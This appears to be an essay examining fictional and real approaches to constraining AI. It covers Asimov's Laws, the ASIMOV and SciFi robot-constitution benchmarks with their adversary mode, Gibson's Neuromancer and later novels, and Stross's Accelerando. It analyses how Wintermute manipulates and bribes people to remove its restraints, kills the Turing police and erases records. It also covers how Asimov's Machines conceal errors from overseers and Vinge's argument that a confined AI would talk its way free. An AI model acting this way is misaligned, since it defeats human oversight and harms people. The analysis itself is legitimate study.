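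Asimov later had the Machines reach a version of this objection themselves. According to "…That Thou Art Mindful of Him", they solved the ecological crisis and then phased themselves out, because they reasoned that they would harm people by becoming a crutch. On this view, a benevolent ruler has to count the loss of self-government as a harm, rather than as a separate value to weigh against welfare. The research director thinks they were wrong to go. Nobody had asked the public whether it wanted the Machines to rule or to leave.

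The third premise is the weakest, because the people in the story cannot check it. A Machine with a slightly wrong aim would also cause small unexplained losses, and might also refuse to discuss them. Calvin treats each apparent mistake as further proof of the Machines' wisdom. People could not test a Machine by ignoring its instructions, since it allows for that. Comparing the four Machines would not help either, because, as Calvin points out, each relies on the others' results, so an error in one spreads to all. The Machines also push the people keenest to find fault with them out of their jobs.

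Weaker versions of the first two premises might be defensible, for example if the Machines only prevented famine and war and the public knowingly agreed to it. But that agreement would mean little if nobody could find out that the Machines had gone wrong. When Byerley asks how people can take a chance on Calvin being right, she answers only that they must. Her argument is a reasonable one for machine advice that people can check and refuse, but a poor one for machine rule.

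### Would anyone build machines with rules?

Calvin also assumes that the Laws will stay in the machines. In his 1993 essay Vinge argued that they would not. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous machines. Banning those machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. He regretted this, because he found Asimov's dream wonderful. In it, a willing slave a thousand times more capable than its owner could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free.

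Asimov's own stories support the claim that rules reduce a machine's abilities. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep rescuing people whose work exposes them briefly to gamma rays that do them little harm. Officials therefore order robots whose First Law forbids them to injure people but doesn't require them to prevent harm. Clarke explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. In "…That Thou Art Mindful of Him", the Laws take up most of a robot's brain, and a brain without them might weigh a milligram.

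Asimov leaves out competition. A single company makes all the robots and rents them out rather than selling them, so no rival can offer a cheaper model without the Laws. Even without competition, the officials in "Little Lost Robot" want a less safe machine.

Vinge's argument is much stronger for weapons, which their owners want to do harm, and for rival states, which no common law restrains, than for consumer products. Safety is often part of what a customer is paying for, and few people would want a kitchen robot that chops quickly but can't tell a hand from food. Within one country, courts and regulators can also make dangerous models unprofitable. The argument also depends on how much of a machine's ability a safety rule takes away, which Vinge did not estimate. Buyers may not care about a loss of one per cent, but they will care a great deal about a loss of half.

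### The Laws in real machines

In *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, the novelist Robert J. Sawyer (1991) wrote that the Laws were not guiding AI research, although people kept telling him they were. Clarke thought they still influenced roboticists, if only subconsciously, so he examined them as a serious design. He doubted that anyone could test whether a complex machine complied with them, especially in war. He also warned that a machine's values would probably be scattered throughout its system, so later generations would have trouble finding and changing them.

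In 2004, when the Hollywood film *I, Robot* came out, the Singularity Institute, a research group co-founded by Yudkowsky, put up a website, "3 Laws Unsafe", to warn that the Laws were a storytelling device and no way to make real AI safe. In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) object to the assumption of "functional morality", the idea that a robot understands enough to make moral decisions. The first of their replacement laws applies to the people who deploy a robot. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the website of CRASAR, a rescue-robotics centre, Murphy explained that researchers were taking Asimov's Laws seriously as a framework for discussing how people and robots work together, and added that the hate mail had already started.

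Roboticists that year also had a simpler objection: the Laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models removed this objection because they take instructions in English. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team wrote a "robot constitution" by hand, a list of rules that goes into the prompt of the model controlling a robot. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues generated such rules automatically and built a test for them, the ASIMOV Benchmark.

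The researchers started from ordinary pictures of homes and offices and had an image model add a hazard, such as a small child or a chainsaw. A language model then wrote instructions for the scene, some of them harmful, and a rule to prevent the harmful ones ("I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being"). The researchers drew more questions from American hospital reports of injuries and from invented dilemmas. In the main test, they ask a model whether an instruction violates its constitution and count how often the answer agrees with human judgement. In a second, "adversary" mode, they tell the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution. They also had a model look for situations where a rule fails and amend the rule to cover them. The First Law, for instance, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures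 the patient.

For a companion test, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall the decisions that robots and AIs make in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and to write alternatives to each. This gave 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. Three people judged 264 of the answers, from six works including "Runaround", and the main results cover the 189 on which all three agreed. The machines' decisions in the fiction matched the human judgements only 21.2 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage agreement between Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and human judgement on both tests.

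| Rules in the prompt | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversary | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 79.4 | 23.3 |
| Three Laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 91.0 | 70.9 |
| Three Laws, amended once | 83.0 | 56.5 | 95.8 | 45.0 |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction, amended ten times | 85.8 | 81.4 | 91.5 | 92.3 |

The top row understates how well the model does without rules, because it was then asked a vaguer question, whether the action was desirable. Even so, the Three Laws add only 1.5 points on the ASIMOV Benchmark when the model is behaving normally. They help far more when its sense of good and bad is reversed. The amended Laws equal the highest normal score in the science-fiction study, but they beat Asimov's wording by only nine answers out of 189, and they do much worse in adversary mode. The researchers explain differences of this kind by saying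 that general rules leave more to the model's own judgement, which doesn't help when that judgement is corrupt. A one-line rule to do what is best for humanity, in effect a Zeroth Law on its own, scores 91.0 per cent on the science-fiction questions in normal mode and 44.4 per cent in adversary mode. Sermanet and colleagues also warn that maximising the benefit to humanity could hurt individuals, as it hurts Vrasayana.

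Both studies test judgement, so they don't measure how much ability a robot loses by following rules, but they do show one loss of the kind Vinge had in mind. The constitution with the best average on the ASIMOV Benchmark, 84.3 per cent, runs to about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel, and a robot that has to process all of it before acting is slow. A different constitution, generated from science fiction and 24 times shorter, scores 82.3 per cent. By that measure, a robot loses fairly little ability by being made safe, though Vinge was thinking of machines far beyond human ability, and a model that marks answers right or wrong is far less capable than that.

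The science-fiction study concludes, more boldly, that broad intelligence brings common sense with it, so an AI is unlikely to turn the world into paperclips by misunderstanding an order. The evidence is thin, because the model wrote the questions from stories it already knew, and recognising the decent answer on a page is easier than acting on it. Things can also go wrong without a misunderstanding. Calvin's Machines understood exactly what Byerley was asking about the steel, but declined to tell him.

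## Legal limits on machine intelligence: Gibson's Neuromancer

Asimov's Laws restrict what a robot may do, but not how intelligent it may become. In *Neuromancer* (Gibson, 1984), the law instead limits machines' intelligence and leaves their values alone. Companies and armies own artificial intelligences, and at least one AI is a Swiss citizen, but the law in effect bans Good's intelligence explosion by forbidding any AI to make itself smarter and anyone to help it do so.

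The hero, Case, is a hacker whose former employers damaged his nerves so that he could no longer enter cyberspace (Gibson's word, which engineers later adopted, for a shared space in which users see and move through the world's data). A man called Armitage pays a clinic to repair Case and hires him for a burglary, along with Molly, a bodyguard with blades under her fingernails. The crew steal a recording of a dead hacker's mind, known as the Dixie Flatline. They gradually learn that an AI called Wintermute controls Armitage and is paying them to break into Wintermute's own computers and remove its restraints.

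### The restraints on Wintermute

An international agency, the Turing Registry, records a number and a code name for each AI and has its own police. "Wintermute" is the code name of an AI owned by Tessier-Ashpool, a reclusive family company that also owns most of Freeside, an orbital resort. Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship, but the company owns its mainframe in Berne and its original software. The Flatline finds this funny and compares it to owning a man's brain while his thoughts hold a passport. Citizenship does not give the AI autonomy. Case says that some AIs are barely smarter than dogs, and that the smartest are as smart as the Turing police allow.

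The hardware also contains a restraint, which somebody has to release by speaking a password to a jewelled mechanical head in the family's house, the Villa Straylight, just as Case breaks through the software defences. Wintermute's builders wired it so that it couldn't know the password even if Case told it, and it describes itself as "that which knoweth not the word."

Wintermute is half of a mind. The other half, Neuromancer, has its mainframe in Rio. Wintermute makes decisions and acts on the world, but it has so little personality that it borrows the faces and voices of people Case knows. Neuromancer has a personality of its own and can store other people's, including those of the dead. Marie-France Tessier, one of the company's founders, commissioned both. She wanted the machines to make the family's decisions. Her husband, Ashpool, could not accept this and strangled her. She may have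 divided the mind to keep each half within the legal limit, but no character says so.

Wintermute therefore needs people, even to open a door. The room with the head has an old mechanical lock, a relic of Ashpool's taste for Victorian things, and Wintermute can open electronic doors but cannot turn a metal key. Twenty years before the story, it saw somebody lose the key. It got an eight-year-old boy to leave the key in a drawer, then killed him so that nobody else would find it.

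### The Flatline's remark and what the police do

The Flatline guesses early on that Case is going in to cut the "hard-wired shackles" that stop Wintermute from getting smarter. It says that every AI ever built has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". According to the Flatline, AIs can work hard and buy themselves time to write cookbooks, but the Turing police will wipe any AI within a nanosecond if it starts looking for ways to make itself smarter.

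In the plot, the law is enforced much more slowly than this speech suggests. Wintermute has been preparing its release for years, and nobody has fired the shotgun. When the police finally act, they arrest Case for "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence" and want him to testify in Geneva at Wintermute's trial. Readers who meet the speech on its own, for example in Angry Bear's *Neuromancer* (2025), a review of the novel, will probably picture an automatic execution. The Flatline is repeating what every hacker believes, and seems to understand the law's purpose but overestimate its speed.

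In the same speech, the Flatline explains the delay by saying he can't see how anyone would tell a move by the company from one the AI makes on its own. *Neuromancer Part 2*, a set of university course notes, traces the agency's name to Alan Turing and his test of machine intelligence, which it calls a classic black-box experiment. In Turing's test, a judge who can't see the writer has to decide whether typed answers come from a person or a machine. The police likewise can't see whether a person or an AI is behind a company's actions. Case traces the virus he was sent for the break-in to a firm in Frankfurt, then to its owner in Berne and, after three more steps, to Tessier-Ashpool. An investigator who got that far would have found only a company buying software.

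### Whom Wintermute recruits

Wintermute gets its human help by finding out what each person wants or fears.

| Recruit | What Wintermute needs | Inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Willis Corto, a colonel who went mad after his superiors betrayed his unit | A front man to hire the others | A new personality, "Armitage" |
| Case | A hacker to run the virus | Repaired nerves, money, and sacs of poison in his arteries that will dissolve unless his employer helps him |
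| Molly | A fighter to get into the house | A fee, and later a reason to hate Riviera |
| The Dixie Flatline | Experience of attacking AIs | Erasure, which it has asked for |
| Peter Riviera, an addict who projects illusions | Someone to charm 3Jane, Ashpool's daughter | Drugs |
| The Rastafarians of Zion, an orbital colony | A ship and a pilot | Music and a prophecy, then money |
| 3Jane | The password | Years of whispered hints, including how to sabotage the machine that keeps her father frozen |

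None of the recruits in the table wants a cleverer AI for its own sake. Each has a private reason to help, while any harm from releasing Wintermute would fall on everyone. "You have no care for your species," says Michele, one of the three Turing agents who arrest Case, and she asks what he would take in return for a pact with a demon. Case wants to save his nervous system. The agents let him choose between testifying in Geneva and standing trial at home over a riot in which fourteen people died, but neither would get the poison out of his arteries. He might have agreed to testify if they had offered to remove it.

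Wintermute is good at finding what motivates people but much worse at predicting what they will do. It admits that it improvises rather than plans. Molly walks in on Ashpool's suicide, which Wintermute had thought unlikely. Riviera changes sides for the pleasure of it, and boasts that the AI has only statistics about people. Corto's madness breaks through the Armitage personality before the job is done, and Wintermute kills him by launching his lifeboat with the hatch open. It complains that the Flatline is the only crew member who always does what it expects, because the Flatline is a recording. By Good's definition, Wintermute is not yet an ultraintelligent machine, since plenty of people are better at judging character.

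Neuromancer opposes the merger and also wants Case on its side. It traps him in a simulated beach hut with Linda Lee, his dead girlfriend, and offers to let him stay. After he walks away, it tells him that she was its last line of defence. Both AIs therefore depend on a human, since Wintermute needs Case's help to break the restraints and Neuromancer can keep them in place only by winning him over.

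The last step also depends on people, because 3Jane knows the password and has been refusing to give it. While Molly holds her by the throat, Case shouts that if 3Jane says nothing, her family will go on rebuilding the same walls. "I got no idea at all what'll happen if Wintermute wins," he adds, but at least something will change. 3Jane then gives the password. The scene shows how the prediction barrier might look to someone who can help decide whether to cross it, and Case takes his ignorance as a reason to go ahead.

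### Why the police fail

The Turing police have wide powers. Their treaties let them operate almost anywhere, and Michele tells Case that they will kill him if he doesn't come with them. They are also good detectives. After the clinic in Chiba repaired Case, its owner applied for seven basic patents and now controls three large medical research consortiums. This was unusual for a back-street surgeon, so the agency took notice. It sensibly looks for knowledge with no plausible human source, which can reveal an AI that is cleverer than it should be. Michele says the repair may have been Wintermute's first mistake.

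The agents make the mistake of walking their prisoner through Freeside in the open. Wintermute flies an unmanned aircraft into two of them and kills the third with a gardening robot. The law limits how intelligent an AI can be, but not what it can operate, which for Wintermute includes telephones, door locks, security drones and garden equipment. A much less intelligent machine with the same access could have killed the agents. The Flatline expects the agency to send many more people, but the three die at lunchtime and the merger takes place at about half past eight that evening.

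The owners also fail to control the AIs. The company's computers wake Ashpool from thirty years of frozen sleep to warn him that the AIs have gone mad. He promises to deal with it, but then sets about killing himself. Once the two halves have merged, the new mind takes over the network that holds the agency's records, alters them and erases the evidence of the crime.

### Outside limits and built-in values

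Asimov's engineers try to build machines that cannot choose harm, while the law in *Neuromancer* is meant to keep machines too weak to do much harm, whatever they choose. Each approach would prevent something that the other does not. Wintermute murders a child, which the First Law would make physically impossible. The mathematicians in "The Evitable Conflict" used each brain to help calculate a better one, which would be a crime under the Turing rules by the second or third step.

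An advantage of outside limits is that nobody has to define "harm" or "humanity", the words that cause so much trouble in Asimov's stories. A regulator has to measure intelligence, which is hard, but doesn't have to decide what makes a life good. Mistakes in the machine's values also matter less while it is too weak to act on them.

But an outside limit has to hold every day against everyone who might be bribed, whereas a machine that shared its makers' aims would not be looking for the key. If the restraints on Wintermute had a 95 per cent chance of holding in any given year, they would have only a 36 per cent chance of holding for the twenty years that the key lies in its drawer. Vinge, in his 1993 essay, gave a different reason for thinking it impractical to confine a superhuman machine. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would sooner or later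 come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Gibson's version is more worrying in that respect, because Wintermute is not nearly so far ahead of its jailers and needs only patience and a few people with troubles of their own.

Wintermute does have one built-in value, the wish to merge. It compares itself to a salmon that has to swim upstream, and says that it has thought at great length about the reason and still doesn't know it. Case concludes that Marie-France must have built the compulsion in. If he is right, the rebellion is not spontaneous but follows from an aim that a human designer gave the machine. Human engineers also built the lock that frustrates this aim, and the police concentrate on the lock. Nobody from the agency is shown asking what Wintermute's designer made it want. A limit on any AI's intelligence would leave its aims unexamined, although how dangerous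 it is depends on them as well as on its ability.

Gibson decided who would win, so the novel can show how legal limits might fail but not how often they would. The police might have won if they had taken Case out through a service tunnel. They would still have faced the harder problem that the law gave nearly everyone close to Wintermute a reason to keep quiet and nobody a reason to report it.

### Is the ending a Singularity?

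Some time after the merger, the new mind appears on the wall screen of Case's hotel room, still using a borrowed face. It says that it is no longer Wintermute but "the matrix", the whole of cyberspace, and that Marie-France could not have imagined what it would be like. Case asks whether it is running the world now, and whether it is God. "Things aren't different," it answers. "Things are things." It talks to its own kind, and has already found another such mind in transmissions from the Centauri system, recorded in the 1970s, when no one on Earth could recognise or answer them. Case throws a steel star into the screen. He spends his money on a new pancreas and liver, a new computer and a ticket home, and finds work.

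SuperSummary's study guide to *Neuromancer* interprets the novel as a warning about the Singularity. It says the crew's mission is to create an entity that can keep improving itself outside human control, but notes that the novel never uses the term. Gibson dated the manuscript July 1983, six months after Vinge's piece appeared in *Omni*, a magazine that also published Gibson. He may have come across the word by then, but nothing in the novel shows that he had.

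Several details support this reading. The police treat any increase in an AI's intelligence as a threat to the species, which makes little sense unless they fear that one increase will lead to another. The founder who planned the mind could not picture the result. The mind wakes up as the whole network, which is also very close to the second of the four routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge listed nine years later.

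The study guide's account still goes further than the plot. The merger is a single large improvement, which people carry out with a virus and a password. In Good's argument this would be only the first step, and Gibson doesn't show a second. The merged mind describes its size and says it has found others like itself, but it doesn't mention redesigning itself. The novel does have a passage about exponential growth, in which Case remembers the story of a king who doubles the coins on each square of a chessboard, but it describes a forest of glass spines that he feels growing out of his eyes during the attack.

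*Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Life*, a chapter in a 2012 companion to literature and science edited by Bruce Clarke and Manuela Rossini, supports the other reading. It suggests that the idea of the Singularity perhaps "haunted" *Neuromancer*, but notes that the AI doesn't take over after its release and instead "loses all interest in the human world". That is a little too strong, since the AI pays the crew, gets Case's brain to produce the enzyme that frees him from the poison, and calls on him at his hotel. But it is mostly settling old debts, and it shows no sign of having plans for people in general.

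Case's unchanged life is weaker evidence that the merger changed nothing than it first appears. He is one criminal with no curiosity about AI, and the book follows him only briefly after the merger. The assurance that nothing is different comes from the successor to an AI that impersonated people throughout the story. On the last page, Case sees small figures of Neuromancer, Linda Lee and himself in cyberspace. Somebody has apparently copied him without asking, which is a considerable change for him.

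Even so, the second reading fits the novel better. A Singularity requires change too fast and strange for people to follow, but hardly anyone in the novel notices the merger. *Neuromancer* also exposes an assumption in Vinge's argument, that superhuman minds would want to act in the human world. While Wintermute was still restricted, it gave away one surgical technique, and the back-street clinic that received it came to control three medical research consortiums. If the merged mind had kept handing out knowledge on that scale, Case's world might soon have become unrecognisable. Instead, the mind found someone in the Centauri system to talk to. Gibson's two sequels take up what became of it.

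## Change without a single event: Gibson's later novels

Gibson's novels after *Neuromancer* keep returning to diffuse change, in which the world is transformed gradually, unevenly and often without people noticing. The motor car changed the world in this way. The change took decades and reached some countries long before others, and most people who lived through it noticed only pieces of it, such as a blacksmith closing down or a new suburb going up. Two of the three series discussed here also include a definite event, though hardly anyone recognises it.

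### What became of the merged mind

*Count Zero* (1986) is set about seven years after the merger in *Neuromancer*. Hackers now meet beings in cyberspace that behave like the gods of Haitian Vodou, and some make deals with them. One character says cyberspace sounds "a little more crowded" every year, and that ten years earlier top hackers would have thought you crazy for claiming to talk with ghosts there. In an abandoned part of the Tessier-Ashpool family's orbital home, a machine assembles boxes of old gloves, dolls and circuit board, which sell on Earth as the work of an unknown artist. It tells the woman who traces them that it was once everywhere, and that this bright time broke.

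By *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988), some people speak of "When It Changed". Angie Mitchell, a film star who can enter cyberspace without a computer, asks her studio's AI about the stories about it. The AI says that in some versions hidden people live in the matrix, and in others the matrix itself is all-knowing. One of the Vodou figures later tells her that there was a single mind, that its centre failed, and that the fragments took on the forms of Vodou because those suited them best.

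Readers of *Neuromancer* know almost to the minute when this change began. Some fifteen years later, the people living with its results know it through myths rather than any historical record, and most go to work as before.

### Nodal points

In *Idoru* (1996), Colin Laney can look through masses of data and sense "nodal points", places where something is about to happen. He owes this talent to an experimental drug he took as a child in an orphanage. At first the nodal points concern individuals. While working for a tabloid television company, he becomes certain that a woman whose records he is studying will kill herself. He goes to stop her, but she dies anyway.

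In *All Tomorrow's Parties* (1999), Laney, ill and living in a cardboard box in a Tokyo station, senses a nodal point for the whole world. The last one of this size was in 1911. Nobody in the novel can explain what happened then, though it seems to have started in 1906, when a wagon killed Marie Curie's husband in Paris. Cody Harwood, a public-relations magnate with the same talent as Laney, wants to steer the coming change so that he keeps his power afterwards. He has helped to put machines that copy objects at a distance into a chain of convenience stores. At the climax Rei Toei, a pop star who had existed only as software, steps out of the machine in every branch at once, in a human body.

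Laney can tell that a change is coming but not what it will be, which is roughly the position of anyone who predicts a date for the Singularity and also believes in the prediction barrier. This is a weakness in a method of forecasting, because if nobody can say what changed in 1911, nobody can show that Laney is wrong about it. Gibson offered Laney's gift as a metaphor rather than a method. He told Antony Johnston of Spike Magazine in August 1999 that it stood for what he does himself, which is to walk around and notice bits of the future that are already here, by a process he described as non-rational.

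Johnston also asked whether he would write more about Rei. Gibson said no, because her world would be "on the other side of a technological singularity" and he couldn't even imagine it. More than twenty years later, in an interview with Kluger (2020), *Sci-Fi Novelist William Gibson on the Invention of the Term "Cyberspace"*, he regretted having hurried "the emergence of the singularity" in that novel, where in effect he had written "and it happens". He wished he had taken two months off and then revised the last 30 pages. So although Gibson is famous for mocking the Singularity, by his own account he put one into a book. He agreed with Johnston that the book's ending is a paradox in which everything changes but, for most ordinary people, nothing does.

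### The jackpot

*The Peripheral* (2014) has no hidden event. Flynne Fisher lives in a poor American town in the near future, and Wilf Netherton, a publicist, lives in London about seventy years later. They communicate through a mysterious server that can send information, but not objects, into the past. Between their times comes the "jackpot", a catastrophe that Netherton calls "more a climate than an event". *Rereading Gibson's THE PERIPHERAL. Thoughts on Writing* (Rucker, 2019) quotes the passage in which Flynne hears about it. The causes include droughts, crop failures, vanishing honeybees, failing antibiotics, and diseases that were historic events without ever being "the one big pandemic". Science made great advances during the worst of it, but "not all at once, no one big heroic thing". The advances included cleaner energy, a better way to take carbon out of the air, new drugs, nanotechnology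 and printed food, but people kept dying.

In Gizmodo's *William Gibson On the Apocalypse, America, and The Peripheral’s Ending*, an interview from the autumn the novel came out, Gibson describes the jackpot as killing 80 per cent of humanity over 40 years. At an even rate, the population would halve every 17 years, and a town of 1,000 people would have 39 fewer after the first year. That is slower than a nuclear war, but everyone in the town would notice it. People would overlook the jackpot mainly in its early stages, and Gibson thinks they are overlooking it now. "It's been happening for at least 100 years," he told Dunn (2020), in *William Gibson on the apocalypse*.

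Netherton explains that the very rich ended up richer because fewer people were left to own things. His London belongs to "the klept", a loose oligarchy descended from Russian tycoons and the City's financiers. Lowbeer, a police official there, says the klept welcomed the jackpot.

A burst of invention during a collapse resembles accelerating change without any superhuman machine behind it, but it isn't evidence that such change is possible. Gibson admitted to Dunn that the nanotechnology was "deliberately hand-wavy", and that he included it so he would still have a twenty-second-century London to write about.

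The sequel, *Agency* (2020), does have a remarkable AI. It takes place partly in an alternative 2017 in which Hillary Clinton is president and a crisis over the Syrian city of Qamishli threatens nuclear war. A start-up hires Verity Jane to test a digital assistant called Eunice. Babelniche's *William Gibson Reading "Agency"* (2020) describes Eunice as cobbled together from various military programs and an upload (a copy of a human mind that runs on a computer). Eunice soon orders coffee, has a courier deliver a bag of cash and commissions a drone. *Russell Letson and Gary K. Wolfe Review Agency by William Gibson* (2020) quotes her reason: "Gives us agency."

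In *Discussing AGENCY with William Gibson + Excerpts*, Rucker (2020) says he was counting on Eunice to stop the war. Instead, the president stops it almost alone, with a slight push from Eunice that nobody sees. At the end, Eunice makes herself available to everyone, which Rucker welcomes as "product support by a benevolent god". Verity mostly watches, and Gibson told Rucker that she has about as much power over events as most of us do. He said he had deliberately withheld the treat that thriller readers usually get.

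### Date, cause, speed, reach and warning

| | The Singularity, in Vinge's version | The merged mind | *All Tomorrow's Parties* | The jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Probably between 2005 and 2030 | One evening, which almost nobody could name | One moment, which Laney senses in advance | None |
| Cause | Superhuman intelligence | Two AIs merge | Several trends meet, and Rei gains a body | Climate, disease, extinctions and human numbers |
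| Speed | Faster than any earlier technical revolution | Instant, then years of rumour | A long build-up, then instant | 40 years of mass death, after a century or more of causes |
| Who is affected | Everyone | Mostly hackers, at first | Unclear, and most people carry on | Everyone, but the rich gain |
| What people can know beforehand | That it is coming, but not what follows | Nothing, outside a small crew | That it is coming, but not what it is | A great deal |

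The jackpot rivals the Singularity as a picture of the future. Its causes would operate even if nobody ever built a thinking machine, and people could foresee them. Anyone who expects it also has different work to do, because the danger comes from things already in use, such as cars, aircraft and farm antibiotics.

The merged mind and Rei's arrival both need something like a superhuman machine, so they are not rivals in this sense. They suggest how a Singularity might look to people with no access to the laboratory or the data. The best example of this view from inside, though, is Flynne's town in *The Peripheral*, where no AI is responsible. Netherton's associates have seventy years more science than she does and can make almost unlimited money in her time, which Gibson called "literally magical". A company they run through her family is soon buying businesses and politicians. The neighbours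 see a local firm doing surprisingly well, while people in London can see that a far more capable power has entered a society and changed the course of its history within months. Gibson told The Rumpus (2015) that Flynne ends up living in "a literal conspiracy theory", with Lowbeer scripting events, and that he meant the apparently happy ending to frighten people.

The town could have fared worse. Other Londoners open alternative pasts as a hobby, and one collector in Berlin keeps the people in his at war so that he can take the weapons they invent.

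People living through such a change could not tell from their impressions whether it was sharp or diffuse, but measurements might help. Under steady doubling no date stands out, so each generation can believe that the great change is just ahead, and historians can later place it wherever they like. A character in *The Peripheral* complains that people "bolt labels" on pieces of history and then treat the labels as real. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, one date does stand out, whether or not anyone has noticed.

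### Gibson's objections, and a reply

Gibson's doubts about a sudden break are mostly about the people who expect one. In a 2014 Gizmodo interview, he said that our culture imagines every apocalypse as abrupt. He said we picture waking up to streets full of walking poisonous plants, but not to an ozone layer slightly more tattered than it was the night before. He pointed out that the passenger pigeons also had an apocalypse, which took a long time because "we had to eat them all". In The Quietus' *Missing The Jackpot* (2020), he observed that nobody stands on a street corner with a sandwich board announcing that the world will end in 200 to 250 years.

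Gibson told Dunn that the idea that rapid technological change will suddenly solve humanity's problems is most popular among the very wealthy, and that it often serves as an excuse for not changing. This fits his phrase "the geek rapture", which compares the Singularity to the Christian belief that God will suddenly carry believers up to heaven. When The Washington Post reported the phrase, it explained the Singularity as a merging of man and machine "in some kind of climax". Vinge's version doesn't require any merging, so it is unclear how much of the idea Gibson meant to dismiss.

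Gibson has been more open-minded about AI. In Gizmodo's *William Gibson reveals a “secret experiment” in his Bridge Trilogy* (2010), he suggested that the intelligent computer was partly a myth, and that in thirty years people might laugh at anyone who had expected one. What arrives instead might be made largely of other people and never sleep or forget, and he thought it might be stranger than a machine that argues it is sentient. In 2020 he told Kluger that even experts disagreed about AI, and passed on the suggestion that a sentient AI would more likely be a heavily modified human mind, in a living body, with all the system's capacities. Michigan Public (2020) reported his view that AI would need a human sensibility to reach the next level. He made all these remarks before ChatGPT came out in 2022, when talking to a computer usually meant Siri or Alexa. He described his Eunice-like characters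 as a longing for better versions of those assistants.

A blogger who writes as Singularity Utopia (2011) answered the "rapture" jibe directly in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, arguing that the Singularity is the opposite of religion because it rests on confidence in human science and technology, not faith in supernatural powers. This is partly fair. People can want something for religious reasons and still be right that it will happen. But people can also be confident in science and expect its results to arrive slowly and unevenly, as happens in *The Peripheral*.

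Vinge's 1993 essay has a better reply to the diffuse view. He expected an intellectual runaway to outpace every previous technical revolution, and thought that the event that set it off might surprise even the researchers. If computers were by then embedded in everything, it might seem as if our artefacts as a whole "had suddenly wakened". Yudkowsky warned that human history is a poor guide to self-improving machines, and his warning also applies to predictions based on how slowly earlier technologies spread. Gibson's point about our taste for sudden endings doesn't answer this argument. He also knows that sudden endings are possible, since he grew up under the threat of nuclear war and told Gizmodo that such a war nearly happened several times.

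Vinge's reply is strongest for software, which can reach a billion phones in a day. Power stations, hospitals and laws take years, even if something cleverer than any engineer designs them. A break could therefore be sudden in the laboratory but gradual nearly everywhere else, unless the new machines both could and wanted to speed up the rest.

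## Living through runaway growth: Stross's Accelerando

Stross (2005), in *Accelerando*, describes machines that speed up everything else, until they are taking planets apart for building material. The book follows three generations of the Macx family. Its nine stories, published between June 2001 and December 2004, are grouped into three parts, "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". In an interview carried by Black Belt News Network, Stross named as an inspiration the Extropians' mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed self-improving AI and space colonies. A review on Fourmilab calls the scenario essentially that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Computing power keeps growing exponentially, and short news bulletins between the scenes report its progress.

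### Manfred's agents

"Lobsters", the opening story, takes place in Amsterdam in the early 2010s. Manfred Macx thinks up inventions, patents them and gives them away, and the people who profit from them pay for his hotels and flights. He can keep this up because much of his thinking goes on outside his head. His glasses connect him to a "metacortex", a cloud of software agents that search, filter and argue on his behalf. They borrow computing power wherever they find it, even from his robot cat, Aineko, and share what they have learned while he sleeps.

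By the second story, "Troubadour", the agents are also altering Manfred's feelings. He is divorcing Pamela, who chases tax exiles for the American government, and he still longs for her. To make the divorce easier, the metacortex uses electrodes in his brain to fill his dreams of her with revulsion. He knows about the treatment but sometimes feels like a puppet.

In "Tourist", a teenage thief in Edinburgh snatches Manfred's glasses, leaving him sitting on the pavement, unable to remember why he came to the city. The thief puts them on, and they feed him so much of Manfred's business that he sets off for Manfred's meeting, with only a stray thought about boots left of his own. "In a very real sense, the glasses *are* Manfred," Stross writes. The glasses are an example of Vinge's third route to superhuman intelligence, a close link between person and computer. Each addition to them was useful,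 and Manfred chose most of them, but nobody decided that most of him should be kept in something that could be stolen.

### Rights for lobsters

Meanwhile, researchers in San Diego are uploading spiny lobsters. They map one neuron's connections, replace the neuron with electrodes that deliver the same outputs from a simulation, and repeat until the simulation covers the whole nervous system. The uploaded lobsters absorb an expert system (an older kind of AI that reasons from stored rules), escape onto the website of the Moscow Windows NT User Group, and phone Manfred to ask for help getting away from people.

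Manfred finds the lobsters a job. An investor, Bob Franklin, wants to build a self-replicating factory on a comet, too far away for anyone on Earth to control, and his engineers cannot write an AI capable of running it. Manfred suggests using the lobsters, provided Franklin employs them instead of buying them. Franklin protests that they are only ten million simulated neurons attached to a language program, and Manfred answers that somebody will say the same about Franklin once he uploads himself.

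The argument holds even if the uploaded lobsters aren't clever. If the law treats them as property because they are software, it will have to treat an uploaded person as property too, unless it can distinguish the two on other grounds. The obvious difference is that a person understands far more than a lobster does, but a court relying on that would have to decide how much understanding is enough.

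Pamela raises a different objection, that destroying an upload isn't killing because the owner can start it again on another machine. One of her tax exiles, who owns the laboratory, hopes to pay his bill with uploaded cats that would guide bombs for the Pentagon. Manfred asks how she would like to wake up a thousand times inside a bomb. His argument is better, because even if a backup might make up for the cat's lost future, it does nothing for the copy in the bomb.

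### Companies that own each other

Companies in the book start to act on their own with very little new technology, because the law already treats a company as a person and a program can do its paperwork. In "Lobsters", the divisions of a broken-up Microsoft create subsidiaries and swap ownership so quickly that by the time a tax demand arrives, the company that owes the money no longer exists, though the same employees are still at the same desks in Mumbai. In "Troubadour", Pamela's lawyer asks who runs one of Manfred's companies. Its president, secretary and chair turn out to be three other companies, which together own all the shares and have regulations written in a programming language.

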